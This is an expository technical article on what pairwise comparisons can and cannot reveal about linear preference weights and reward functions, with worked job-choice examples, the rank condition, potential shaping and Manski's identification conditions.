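# When pairwise comparisons determine preference weights

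## How each comparison rules out weight vectors

A preference weight is a number for how much one feature counts in a person's judgement of an option. Someone comparing two jobs on pay, free time and commute can usually say which is better without being able to say how many times more pay counts than free time. Researchers in several fields therefore show a person two options at a time, record the choices, and look for weights that would have produced them. How precisely the choices determine the weights is largely a matter of geometry.

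Market researchers face this problem in conjoint studies. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe questionnaires in which a customer picks one of two product profiles and the analyst infers "partworths", the weights on the products' attributes. Econometricians fit similar weights to observed choices, and they supplied much of the vocabulary for describing what data can determine. In moral preference elicitation, the options may be the results of a public policy. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, had people compare the overall outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts. These outcomes involve tradeoffs among survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list,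 geography and equity. Their method needed about 40 questions per person.

In artificial intelligence, the weights make up a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), a robot proposes two paths for serving a drink and asks the user which is better. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) covers people's choices between two responses in the same context, where each response is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding.

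### Utility, difference vectors and half-spaces

φ(a) is the list of features of option a, and the weight vector w lists how much each feature counts. The utility of a is w·φ(a), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The person's true weight vector is w*. Utility has to be linear in the weights, but a feature can be anything computable from the option, such as the logarithm of pay or pay multiplied by free time. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) assume only that the analyst knows the map from options to features and that each feature ranges from 0 to 1.

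Linearity is a strong assumption, and researchers make it partly because working without it can require so much information. Zilberstein and colleagues considered utilities known only to never decrease when there is more of any objective. Even for just two people with such utilities, the information needed to find the outcome with the highest total utility can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

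Suppose the person compares options a and b, whose difference vector is x = φ(a) − φ(b). The person prefers a exactly when w*·φ(a) exceeds w*·φ(b), that is, when w*·x > 0. An error-free answer therefore gives the sign of w*·x but not its size. For example, if job A scores 3 on pay, 1 on free time and 2 on shortness of commute, and job B scores 2 on all three, the difference vector is (1, −1, 0). Any other two jobs with the same difference vector would get the same answer. For convenience, we always subtract the rejected option's scores from the preferred option's, so w*·x is never negative.

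The analyst knows x and not w*, so the same inequality becomes a condition on the unknown weights: only vectors w with w·x ≥ 0 agree with the answer. These vectors fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to x. After n answers the candidates are the vectors that lie in all n half-spaces at once, and Wilde and colleagues call this intersection the feasible set. (Ge and colleagues use "version space", Wei and colleagues "ambiguity set".)

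The weight vectors that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set, since any average of two such vectors also satisfies them. The set is also a cone, since any positive multiple of a member is a member. Each of its sides is flat because it is part of one answer's boundary. An answer of "exactly equal" would confine w to the boundary itself. Zilberstein and colleagues allow that answer, whereas *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes a distribution of voters under which exact equality has probability zero. All of this assumes error-free answers, because one mistaken answer can rule out w*.

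Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no sign, so analysts keep one vector for each direction. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the vector of length one, which makes the feasible set a patch on a sphere. Ge and colleagues instead require non-negative weights that sum to one. For non-negative weights, the two conventions carry the same information. For example, (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) has length about 0.644, and dividing by that length gives (0.85, 0.47, 0.23). However, Zilberstein and colleagues note that an estimate within ε of the truth under one convention converts to an estimate within ε√d under the other, where d is the number of features.

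Requiring non-negative weights, unlike fixing their length, assumes something about the person, namely that no feature counts against an option. This is reasonable only if the analyst has defined every feature so that more of it is better, such as "short commute" rather than "minutes of travel". Shi and Knox start with non-negative weights under that assumption and switch to a region that allows negative weights where it fails. Wei and colleagues require only that the weights sum to one, which allows negative weights but excludes every direction whose entries sum to zero or less.

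Normalising also excludes the zero vector, an unwanted solution that satisfies every inequality of the form w·x ≥ 0. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear program, a standard routine for optimising under linear inequalities, to find weights that fit error-free preferences. Instead of normalising, it excludes the zero vector by making each inequality strict with a tolerance of 0.0001.

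### Three answers about jobs

In this example, the true weights on pay, free time and short commute are w* = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), in that order. Because weights are non-negative and sum to one, the possible weight vectors form a triangle. Only one feature counts at each corner, which is pay at (1, 0, 0), free time at (0, 1, 0) and short commute at (0, 0, 1). If the pay corner is drawn at the top, free time at the bottom left and commute at the bottom right, height represents the weight on pay, and w* is slightly above half height, to the left of the centre line.

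In the first comparison, the person prefers a job with one more point of pay and one less point of free time, so x = (1, −1, 0) and pay must weigh at least as much as free time. The line where the two weights are equal runs from the commute corner to the midpoint of the left edge. The comparison rules out all the weight vectors below this line, which make up half the triangle.

Next the person gives up a point of commute for a point of free time. The difference vector is (0, 1, −1), and its boundary runs straight down from the pay corner to the middle of the base. This comparison rules out everything to the right of the boundary. In the remaining region, pay has the largest weight, followed by free time and then commute. This is one of six possible orders, which all cover equal areas, so the region is 1/6 of the triangle.

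Finally, the person chooses one more point of pay even if it means losing a point of free time and a point of commute. Here x = (1, −1, −1), so pay must weigh at least as much as the other two combined. Since the weights sum to one, pay's weight must be at least 1/2. The boundary is a horizontal line at half the triangle's height, and it cuts off the tip that reached down to the centre. The part of the triangle above the line is a half-size copy of the whole, with a quarter of its area, and the feasible set is the left half of that copy.

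| Preferred difference vector | Condition it adds | Corners of what remains | Share of area | Longest distance across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, −1, 0) | pay ≥ free time | (1,0,0), (1/2,1/2,0), (0,0,1) | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1, −1) | free time ≥ commute | (1,0,0), (1/2,1/2,0), (1/3,1/3,1/3) | 1/6 | 0.82 |
| (1, −1, −1) | pay ≥ free time + commute | (1,0,0), (1/2,1/2,0), (1/2,1/4,1/4) | 1/8 | 0.71 |

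The three answers keep 1/2, 1/3 and 3/4 of the region that remained before each one. Each answer rules out half of all directions in the full space of weights, but the fraction it keeps of a region already trimmed by earlier answers or non-negativity depends on where its boundary falls. If the comparison (1, −1, −1) had come first, it would have kept a quarter of the triangle, but the order of the comparisons does not affect the final region.

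Weights in that region still vary widely, from 1/2 to 1 for pay, 0 to 1/2 for free time, and 0 to 1/4 for commute. A person with weights (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), who cares almost only about pay, would give the same three answers.

### Comparisons that need no asking

The answers already determine whether this person would take one more point of pay for one less point of commute, even though that comparison was never asked. Its difference vector, (1, 0, −1), is the sum of (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). If neither of those has a negative value under w, their sum cannot have one either. The same holds for every non-negative combination of the answered difference vectors, which is any sum formed after multiplying each vector by a number that is zero or more.

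The converse also holds. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, prove that the constraints force a preference exactly when its difference vector is a non-negative combination of the constraint vectors. If it is not, some weight vector in the feasible set gives the opposite preference, so no other method of inference could settle the question from the same answers.

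Requiring non-negative weights adds three constraints, equivalent to answers with difference vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A dominated pair, in which one option is at least as good on every feature, therefore adds no information, because the analyst could have predicted the reply. These constraints can also be combined with the person's answers to predict further replies. The vector (2, −1, −2) is twice (1, −1, −1) plus (0, 1, 0), so the person would certainly accept two more points of pay for one less of free time and two less of commute. An answer the person has already given can become redundant in the same way. The first answer, (1, −1, 0), equals the last answer, (1, −1, −1), plus (0, 0, 1), so deleting the first after the last is known would leave the region unchanged. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) discards such redundant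 constraints before drawing the region.

In a small problem, a new comparison can be checked at the corners of the feasible region. For (1, −2, 0), which weighs one point of pay against two of free time, the utility difference is 1 at the corner (1, 0, 0) and −1/2 at (1/2, 1/2, 0). Feasible weights give different answers, so the question is worth asking. (The true weights give −0.05, so the answer is narrowly no.) Ha and Haddawy turn this check into an algorithm, but the number of corners can grow very quickly as features are added. The usual alternative is to solve a linear program for each pair of options, which finds the smallest utility difference that any feasible weight vector allows. If that minimum is not negative, the answers so far settle the pair. In *robust ordinal regression*, a method from decision analysis that *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal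 Regression* (2024) builds on, a preference is "necessary" if every compatible value function agrees with it and "possible" if at least one does.

Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, observe that every difference between two items in a full ranking is a sum of differences between neighbours. For ten jobs, the nine neighbouring differences therefore settle all 45 pairs. They may also settle pairs involving an eleventh job, if its difference from one of the ten is a non-negative combination of the nine. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, had used this kind of inference to bound how many questions a learner must ask a human annotator.

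The features need not be simple. Ha and Haddawy work an example with three yes-or-no attributes where the utility has a term for each attribute and each product of attributes, which makes seven unknown coefficients. The decision maker prefers having the first attribute without the second to having the second without the first, whether or not the third is present. This gives two comparisons, one with the third attribute absent and one with it present. Together with the assumption that each attribute is good to have, they imply something few people would spot by introspection, which is that the decision maker prefers the first and third attributes together to a lottery with a 50% chance of the second and third together, 30% of the first alone and 20% of the second alone. This preference follows from adding 0.2 times the comparison without the third attribute, 0.5 times the comparison with it,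 and 0.5 times the constraint that the third attribute is worth having when the first is present.

### Identification and estimation

After the three answers about jobs, an eighth of the triangle remains. More answers might shrink this region, or it might already be the smallest region the available comparisons can produce.

Econometricians have distinguished identification from estimation, or statistical inference, since Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949. Identification concerns what unlimited data of a given kind would determine, while estimation concerns what a finite amount determines. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate. Identification problems do not, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that solving them takes better data, not more of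 the same. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for varieties of identification, but two are enough for preference weights. The weights are identified if unlimited comparisons of the given kind leave a single possible direction, and partially identified if the comparisons rule out some directions but leave more than one.

Suppose every pair of jobs on offer has one of the three difference vectors the person has already answered about. Further questions would return the same three answers, so the weights would remain partially identified, known only to lie in the eighth of the triangle. Any finite list of options has a milder form of this limitation. Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe how the boundaries for all pairs on the list divide weight space into cells, one for each ranking that some weights can produce. With no ties, a person's answers reveal which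 cell contains w*, but not where in the cell it lies. If the analyst can instead construct a pair with a difference vector in any direction, as *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes, then every wrong weight vector direction has some comparison that rules it out, and further questions can shrink the eighth of the triangle.

The standard polyhedral method in conjoint research picks each question to cut the current region roughly in half, but Wei and colleagues report that nobody had established whether its regions always shrink to a single point. Reducing the area does not necessarily narrow the region down to w*, as the table of job answers suggests. The first answer halved the area but left the longest distance across the region at 1.41. By the end, the area had fallen by a factor of eight and the distance only by half.

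Authors measure the size of the remaining region in different ways. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* lays a fine grid over a disk of possible weights and reports the fraction of grid points that satisfy every constraint. Such fractions depend on how the weights are normalised. The final job region is 12.5% of the triangle but about 10.8% of the non-negative part of the sphere of length-one vectors, though it contains the same directions in both cases. Zilberstein and colleagues use the region's diameter for one of their procedures. The diameter is the longest distance across the region, so it bounds how far any estimate inside it can be from w*.

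Ge and colleagues measure an estimated weight vector differently, by the chance that it gives the wrong answer to a randomly drawn comparison and by its distance from w*. An estimate can predict every answer correctly and still be far from w*. If every pair a person sees has one option that is strictly better on all features, then any weights in the triangle predict every answer perfectly. These include "only pay counts" and "only the commute counts", which are as far apart as two weight vectors in the triangle can be.

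## What no number of comparisons can reveal

Some facts about a person's weights stay hidden no matter how many pairs the person compares, if the new pairs are of the same kind as the old ones.

The most familiar of these is scale, which the job example fixed by convention. Scale remains unknown even when the model allows for errors in the answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the better option is the logistic function of the utility difference, and a more general version divides that difference by a noise level σ. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that multiplying the weights w and σ by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The data therefore can't distinguish someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly from someone who cares mildly and answers carefully. Analysts usually set σ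 to 1, so the length of the estimated weight vector measures the strength of preference relative to the noise. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) describes another common convention, fixing one feature's weight at 1, which requires knowing beforehand that the feature counts in an option's favour.

The ambiguity grows if each option can have its own noise level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each language model response a mean reward and a standard deviation, and proves that pairwise preferences cannot determine both. As a remedy, it proposes adding data that relate each individual response to two fixed thresholds.

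A constant added to every option's utility also has no effect, because it cancels when one utility is subtracted from the other. Such a constant is the weight on a feature that equals 1 for every option. Any feature that is equal within each pair cancels in the same way, even if it varies from pair to pair. If every question offers two jobs in the same city, the answers carry no information about the weight on climate, even if the questions cover twenty cities.

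Sometimes the constant is harder to spot. Suppose an analyst codes a job's sector with three yes-or-no features: public, private and charity. Exactly one of them equals 1 for each job, so adding 5 to all three weights adds 5 to every job's utility. The analyst can learn the differences among the three weights from comparisons, but not their overall level.

### The rank condition

Apart from scale, these ambiguities all have the same algebraic form. Suppose some non-zero vector v is orthogonal to every available difference vector x, meaning that v·x = 0. Then

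(w + v)·x = w·x + v·x = w·x,

so w and w + v give identical answers to every comparison, with or without errors. To exclude every such v, the difference vectors must span all d dimensions. In other words, the analyst needs d difference vectors of which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the vectors span only r dimensions, w can move freely in d − r independent directions, and another pair helps only if its difference vector lies outside the existing span. Li and Xu's equivalent test, when nothing else is known about the weights, is to add up the matrices xxᵀ over the compared pairs and check that the total is invertible.

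Full rank is enough to determine the weights when errors follow a known link function such as the logistic, but not when answers are error-free, because an error-free answer gives only the sign of the difference in value between the two options.

The rank condition can require thousands of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. In LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, the embedding has 4,096 numbers, so fewer than 4,096 comparisons cannot satisfy the condition, whatever the answers are.

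### Two features that always move together

Suppose employers in the jobs example offer more free time only by shortening the commute. In every available pair, the free-time and commute scores then differ by the same number of points, so each difference vector has the form (p, t, t). Under the true weights (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), the utility difference is 0.55p + 0.45t. The vector v = (0, 1, −1) is orthogonal to all these difference vectors, so moving weight between free time and commute leaves every utility difference unchanged.

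| Difference vector | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | (0.55, 0, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (−1, 2, 2) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (−2, 3, 3) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, −1), never offered | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The analyst can still learn the sum of the two weights. If p and t vary enough, the answers narrow this sum towards 0.45, leaving 0.55 for pay. The feasible set then approaches a line segment across the triangle from (0.55, 0.45, 0) to (0.55, 0, 0.45), and more pairs of this form cannot shorten it. Which combination of weights the analyst learns about depends on how the features move together. If the commute score always changed by two points for each point of free time, the analyst would instead learn about the free-time weight plus twice the commute weight.

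Software will often print a single weight for each feature even when the rank condition fails. For this case, Li and Xu show how to select one representative by projecting the weight vector onto the span of the difference vectors, which here gives (0.55, 0.225, 0.225). This vector predicts every available comparison correctly, but its equal weights on free time and commute come entirely from the projection. If one job has one more point of free time and one less of commute than another, the vector predicts indifference, although the person prefers the first job.

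Offering such a job would resolve the ambiguity. Outside knowledge could also resolve it, because Li and Xu's general condition also covers known linear equations among the weights. If the analyst knew that free time counts twice as much as commute, the 0.45 would have to divide into 0.30 for free time and 0.15 for commute.

### Separate scores and shared features

Many rankings, such as those of tennis players, give each item its own score instead of using features. This is the same linear model with one feature per item, which equals 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The rank condition then becomes a condition on a graph that has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that have been compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons joins any two items, one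 added constraint identifies all the scores. A typical constraint is that the scores sum to zero.

If the graph splits into two disconnected groups, an analyst can add 10 to every score in one group without changing the probability of any observed answer. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that no amount of data will then rank two items from different groups. The analyst has to fix one constant for each group, and those constants determine how the groups' scores compare.

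Shared features can remove this obstacle. Li and Xu give an example with four options, A, B, C and D, whose features are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). People compare only A with B and C with D, so the graph is disconnected. Suppose that in the long run they choose B over A 69% of the time and D over C 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with σ = 1, B's utility is about 0.8 above A's, and D's is about 0.2 above C's. If each option has a separate score, these differences don't show how A or B compares with C or D. If the options share feature weights, the differences give two equations, w₁ + w₂ = 0.8 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.2, so w = (0.5, 0.3). B then has a utility of 0.8 and D has 0.5, so B is better than D, although nobody compared the two.

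This conclusion assumes that the same two weights apply in both groups. That assumption cannot be tested with the example's data, because any two choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 fit some pair of weights. *ResponseRank* (2025) is more cautious about language models, stating that comparisons of utility across domains have no grounding if a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code. The two positions are compatible. A model with a feature that distinguishes poems from code fails the rank condition, because both items in every pair have the same value for that feature. Leaving the feature out restores identification only by assuming that its weight is zero.

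Once the model has features, connectedness is also not enough to determine the weights. Comparisons could link every job in the previous example without separating the effects of free time and commute. The problem is worse in models that also give each item its own score. An analyst could change the weight on pay from 0.55 to zero, add 0.55 times each job's pay to that job's separate score, and leave every utility unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore stress features that change from one comparison to another, such as which team plays at home. The alternative is to adopt a convention, such as one Li and Xu describe that requires the separate scores to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with the features. This attributes to the features everything they could explain.

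### Comparisons within one prompt

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt, in which case no comparison links responses to different prompts. If r(q, y) is the reward for response y to prompt q, adding any function g(q) of the prompt alone does not change the result of any comparison. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) state in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that comparisons therefore identify reward differences between responses to the same prompt, but leave an unknown offset in the absolute reward for each prompt.

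Suppose two answers to a medical question have rewards of 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt have rewards of 0 and −1. Adding 10 to both poems' rewards fits the same comparisons equally well, because the difference between them doesn't change. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also can't determine the weight of a feature that describes only the prompt, such as its length or topic, because it adds the same amount to each response's reward. They can determine the weight of some features that combine prompt and response, such as the length of the response multiplied by whether the prompt asks for brevity.

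The same offset appears in Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Han and colleagues show that the reward implied by a trained model has two parts. One is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The other depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison.

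The offset does no harm when picking the best response to a given prompt, but it matters if a developer uses one cut-off score to decide which responses are good enough to send, or uses rewards to find the prompts on which a model performs worst. Both uses compare rewards across prompts, and the labels do not constrain those comparisons.

### Trajectory comparisons and potential shaping

In a sequential task, an agent moves from state to state and receives a reward at each transition. A trajectory is a whole run, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Because the return is linear in the rewards, a reward function is a weight vector with one weight per transition. Each weight's feature is the discounted number of times the trajectory makes that transition.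 The rank condition therefore applies here too.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited comparisons of trajectories determine. Much of the remaining ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero for terminal states, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a to

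R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so every term cancels except the first. The new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential k, every return falls by k and no comparison changes.

For example, take three states called start, middle and end, with γ = 0.5. The agent can go from start to end directly or through the middle, and it receives nothing after reaching the end.

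| | Original rewards | Φ(start) = 0, Φ(middle) = 4 | Φ(start) = 1, Φ(middle) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → middle | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| middle → end | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| start → end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return through the middle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Return of the direct route | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original, the agent earns its reward for leaving the middle state, while in the second column it is rewarded for arriving there. In all three columns, the route through the middle has a return exactly 1 higher. With three unknown rewards and only one return difference, two directions remain free, and the two potentials account for both.

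Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level. Comparisons of complete trajectories then determine the reward function up to potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, except for the rewards for transitions that no trajectory can reach. Those rewards are arbitrary because their features are zero in every pair.

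Comparing fragments of trajectories can reveal much more. If people compare fragments of every length, including an empty fragment with a return of zero, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof uses comparisons between a single transition and the empty fragment. If p is the probability of preferring the transition and the noise level is 1, the transition's reward is log(p/(1 − p)). In the example, people would prefer the step from middle to end over the empty fragment 98% of the time under the original rewards and 50% of the time under either shaped version. However, it is hard to imagine a rater judging a video clip against no clip at all, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on very flexible comparisons and on the exact form of the noise.

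Error-free answers determine less about the rewards. When people compare fragments, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number never changes an answer. In some tasks only this scale remains undetermined among possible transitions, because an exact tie between two fragments fixes the ratio of their rewards. In others, the answers stay the same under any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zeros at zero. For complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues show that shaping and scale both remain ambiguous, but they do not determine the full extent of the ambiguity. They do determine it for people who choose between lotteries over trajectories according to expected return, whose choices leave only shaping, scale and the unreachable transitions undetermined.

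### Three failures of the summed-reward model

People often compare short segments of equal length, and most methods assume that they judge each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that this model is not identifiable in three situations. They require only that the learned reward function have the same optimal policies as the true one, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the weights up to scale. Optimal policies determine which actions are best, so an agent can behave wrongly when this requirement is not met.

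Error-free answers cause one of the failures. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A person who compares outcomes prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, whatever the size of the prize, so the comparisons can't show which action is better. If the prize is 11, the gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average, but if the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better.

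This failure can also occur without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a maze directly, with a penalty of 2, or by a detour of two steps with equal penalties. If people compare single steps, they prefer a detour step to the direct exit whether the step's penalty is 0.5 or 1.5. But the whole detour has a penalty of 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it is the better route only in the first case.

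The model can also fail when runs vary in length. If the number of steps, n, is equal within every pair of segments, adding a constant c to the reward for each step raises both partial returns by nc (without discounting). The difference between them stays the same, so the comparisons cannot reveal c, and errors in the answers do not help. Yet c can reverse the task. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the reward is −1 for each step until the agent reaches its goal. If the reward is +1 instead, the best policy is never to reach the goal. In their experiments on such tasks, the partial-return model performed catastrophically without a special correction. A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), reports that adding certain segment pairs mitigates the problem.

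Comparisons of complete runs would reveal the constant. In the three-state example, adding 1 to each reward raises the return of the route through the middle by 1.5 and the return of the direct route by only 1. This is why Skalse and colleagues do not list the constant among the ambiguities for complete trajectories.

The remaining failure occurs when segments are a single step long, which Knox and colleagues note is the usual case in fine-tuning language models. The discount factor does not affect the partial return of one step, so comparisons cannot reveal it. With the original rewards of the three-state example, the route through the middle is better at γ = 0.5, where it returns 2 and the direct route returns 1. At γ = 0.2, the return of the middle route falls to 0.8, so the direct route is better. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the discount factor is known.

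Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge segments by *regret*, which measures how far a segment's actions fall short of optimal. For each step, regret is the expected return from acting optimally minus the expected return from taking the chosen action and acting optimally afterwards. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so with unlimited comparisons of all segments, the top-ranked ones reveal every optimal action, even if the answers contain no errors and the discount factor is unknown.

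The proof assumes that people compare segments by regret. In the gamble with a prize of 11, they would have to prefer a segment in which the agent gambles and loses 10 to one in which it plays safe, because gambling was the better decision. They would also have to recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder outside their expertise. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a simulated delivery agent and found that regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. The reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one simple environment without chance events, so it does not show how people would judge the losing gamble.

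Identifying the best actions is also not enough to identify the rewards. Potential shaping changes the value of acting optimally and the value of the chosen action by the same amount, so it leaves regret unchanged. Each segment has the same regret under all three reward functions in the table, so a person who compares segments by regret could never reveal whether the reward comes on entering the middle state or on leaving it.

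## When error-free answers leave a single direction

The three answers about jobs satisfy the rank condition, but an eighth of the triangle is still consistent with them. Identifying the weights from error-free answers therefore requires a stronger condition, which is why an analyst can find the weights on some kinds of features but never on others.

### The cone of settled comparisons

As before, each difference vector x points towards the preferred option, so w*·x ≥ 0. A reported tie counts as two answers, x and −x. Let C be the closed convex cone generated by the answers, which contains every non-negative combination of these vectors and the limits of such combinations. Apart from the limits, C consists of the comparisons we don't need to ask about because the earlier answers already determine the reply.

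Let H be the half-space of all vectors z with w*·z ≥ 0, which contains every trade the person would accept. Each answered vector is in H, and so is every non-negative combination or limit of such vectors, so C always lies inside H. **w\* is identified up to scale if and only if C = H**, that is, when the answers already imply, at least in the limit, every other answer the person could give.

To prove this, suppose first that C = H, and let w be any non-zero weight vector in the feasible set. Since w·x ≥ 0 for every answered x, the same inequality holds for non-negative combinations of the answered x and their limits, and so for every z in H. If z is orthogonal to w*, both z and −z are in H, so w·z = 0. Thus w is orthogonal to every vector orthogonal to w*, so w = tw* for some number t. Since w* is itself in H, w·w* = t|w*|² cannot be negative. Since w is non-zero, t must be positive, so w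 has the same direction as w*.

Now suppose that C does not contain some vector z in H. A plane through the origin can separate a closed convex cone from any point outside it, so there is a vector w with w·x ≥ 0 for every x in C and w·z < 0. This w agrees with every answer and is in the feasible set. But w*·z ≥ 0, so w is not a positive multiple of w*, and the feasible set contains at least two directions.

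Reading a strict preference as w·x > 0 instead of w·x ≥ 0 doesn't change the result. If w satisfies the weak inequalities and has a different direction from w*, then w + w* satisfies the strict ones and also has a different direction from w*. A similar argument shows that knowing the weights are non-negative rarely helps with identification, although it makes the feasible set smaller. If all the true weights are positive, an analyst can add a small amount of any other feasible vector to w* without making a weight negative, so the assumption can affect identification only when a true weight is zero.

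### Near ties on both sides

A vector v orthogonal to w* describes a trade that leaves the person indifferent. For w* = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), one such trade is (0, 1, −2), which gains one point of free time and loses two points on commute. The person would accept (0, 1, −1.99) and refuse (0, 1, −2.01). Those two answers put the ratio of the free-time weight to the commute weight between 1.99 and 2.01, and asking about trades closer to (0, 1, −2) would narrow that range towards 2.

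This suggests a sufficient condition that is easier to use. Suppose there are d − 1 linearly independent trades that leave the person indifferent, and that for each such trade v, the available pairs include both accepted and refused trades arbitrarily close to v in direction. The accepted trades approach v, and the refused trades, once reversed to point towards the preferred option, approach −v, so C contains both v and −v. Since the d − 1 indifferent trades span the plane orthogonal to w*, C contains that whole plane. If some answer x also has w*·x > 0, then C contains all of H, because every z in H is a non-negative multiple of x plus a vector in that plane.

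Only the direction of a difference vector matters. A trade of 100 points of free time for 199 of commute is as informative as a trade of 1 point for 1.99, so large differences can replace fine ones. The condition is also slightly stronger than necessary. With three features, near ties in three directions spaced evenly around the plane of exact ties would be enough, even if the analyst could approach each direction from only one side.

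### Finite questionnaires and exact ties

Finitely many strict answers can never narrow the weights to a single direction. Let m be the smallest value, across all the answers, of the utility difference w*·x divided by the length of x. If w is less than m away from w*, then w·x differs from w*·x by less than m times the length of x, so w·x is still positive and w gives the same answers. In the job example, the third answer has the smallest value, 0.10/√3, so every vector within about 0.057 of w* is feasible. More questions can shrink this distance, but no finite number can reduce it to zero.

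The same argument applies to unlimited data if the difference vectors come from a finite list and none of them is a tie, because repeating a question does not change m.

An exact tie, unlike a strict answer, confines w to a plane. Suppose the person reports ties on (0, 1, −2) and (3, −5, −1). The first tie means that free time is worth twice as much as commute. The second means that three points of pay are worth five of free time plus one of commute, or 11 of commute. The weights are then in the ratio 11 : 6 : 3, which gives (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) exactly. In general, d − 1 independent ties confine w to a line through the origin, and one strict answer shows which half of the line contains w.

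This is a fragile way to learn the weights, because people may call two options equal when they are merely close. For (1, −2, 0), the true utility difference is −0.05. If the person calls both this and (0, 1, −2) ties, the weights come out as about (0.571, 0.286, 0.143). These are close, but the analyst has ruled out w* and, with no uncertainty left, has no sign of the error. Many questionnaires avoid the problem by not allowing ties. An indifferent person must then pick an option, and the analyst learns only that w·x ≥ 0.

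### Manski's conditions

An analyst who does not know w* cannot tell in advance which trades will be near ties, so econometricians have looked for conditions on the features that guarantee enough near ties whatever the weights are. The best-known conditions come from Charles Manski's work in 1975 and 1985 on yes-or-no outcomes that depend on whether a weighted sum of features plus an error is above zero. In a comparison, the features are the differences between the two options. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (Rosen and Ura, 2020) summarises Manski's requirements for the features as a rank condition and one continuous feature with large support (the range of values that occur). *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) states that this feature must have a non-zero weight, and that its support must be the whole number line whatever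 values the other features take.

Suppose pay is the continuous feature. Dividing by its weight turns w* into about (1, 0.545, 0.273). If one job has f more points of free time and g more points of commute than another, the person prefers it when its pay minus the other job's pay is above −(0.545f + 0.273g). A wrong weight vector (1, b, c) puts this threshold at −(bf + cg). Full rank ensures that the two thresholds differ for some pairs on offer. Since pay varies continuously over the whole line, some of these pairs have a pay difference between the two thresholds, and the wrong vector predicts the wrong choice for them. A vector with a zero or negative weight on pay also predicts the wrong choice when the pay difference is large enough.

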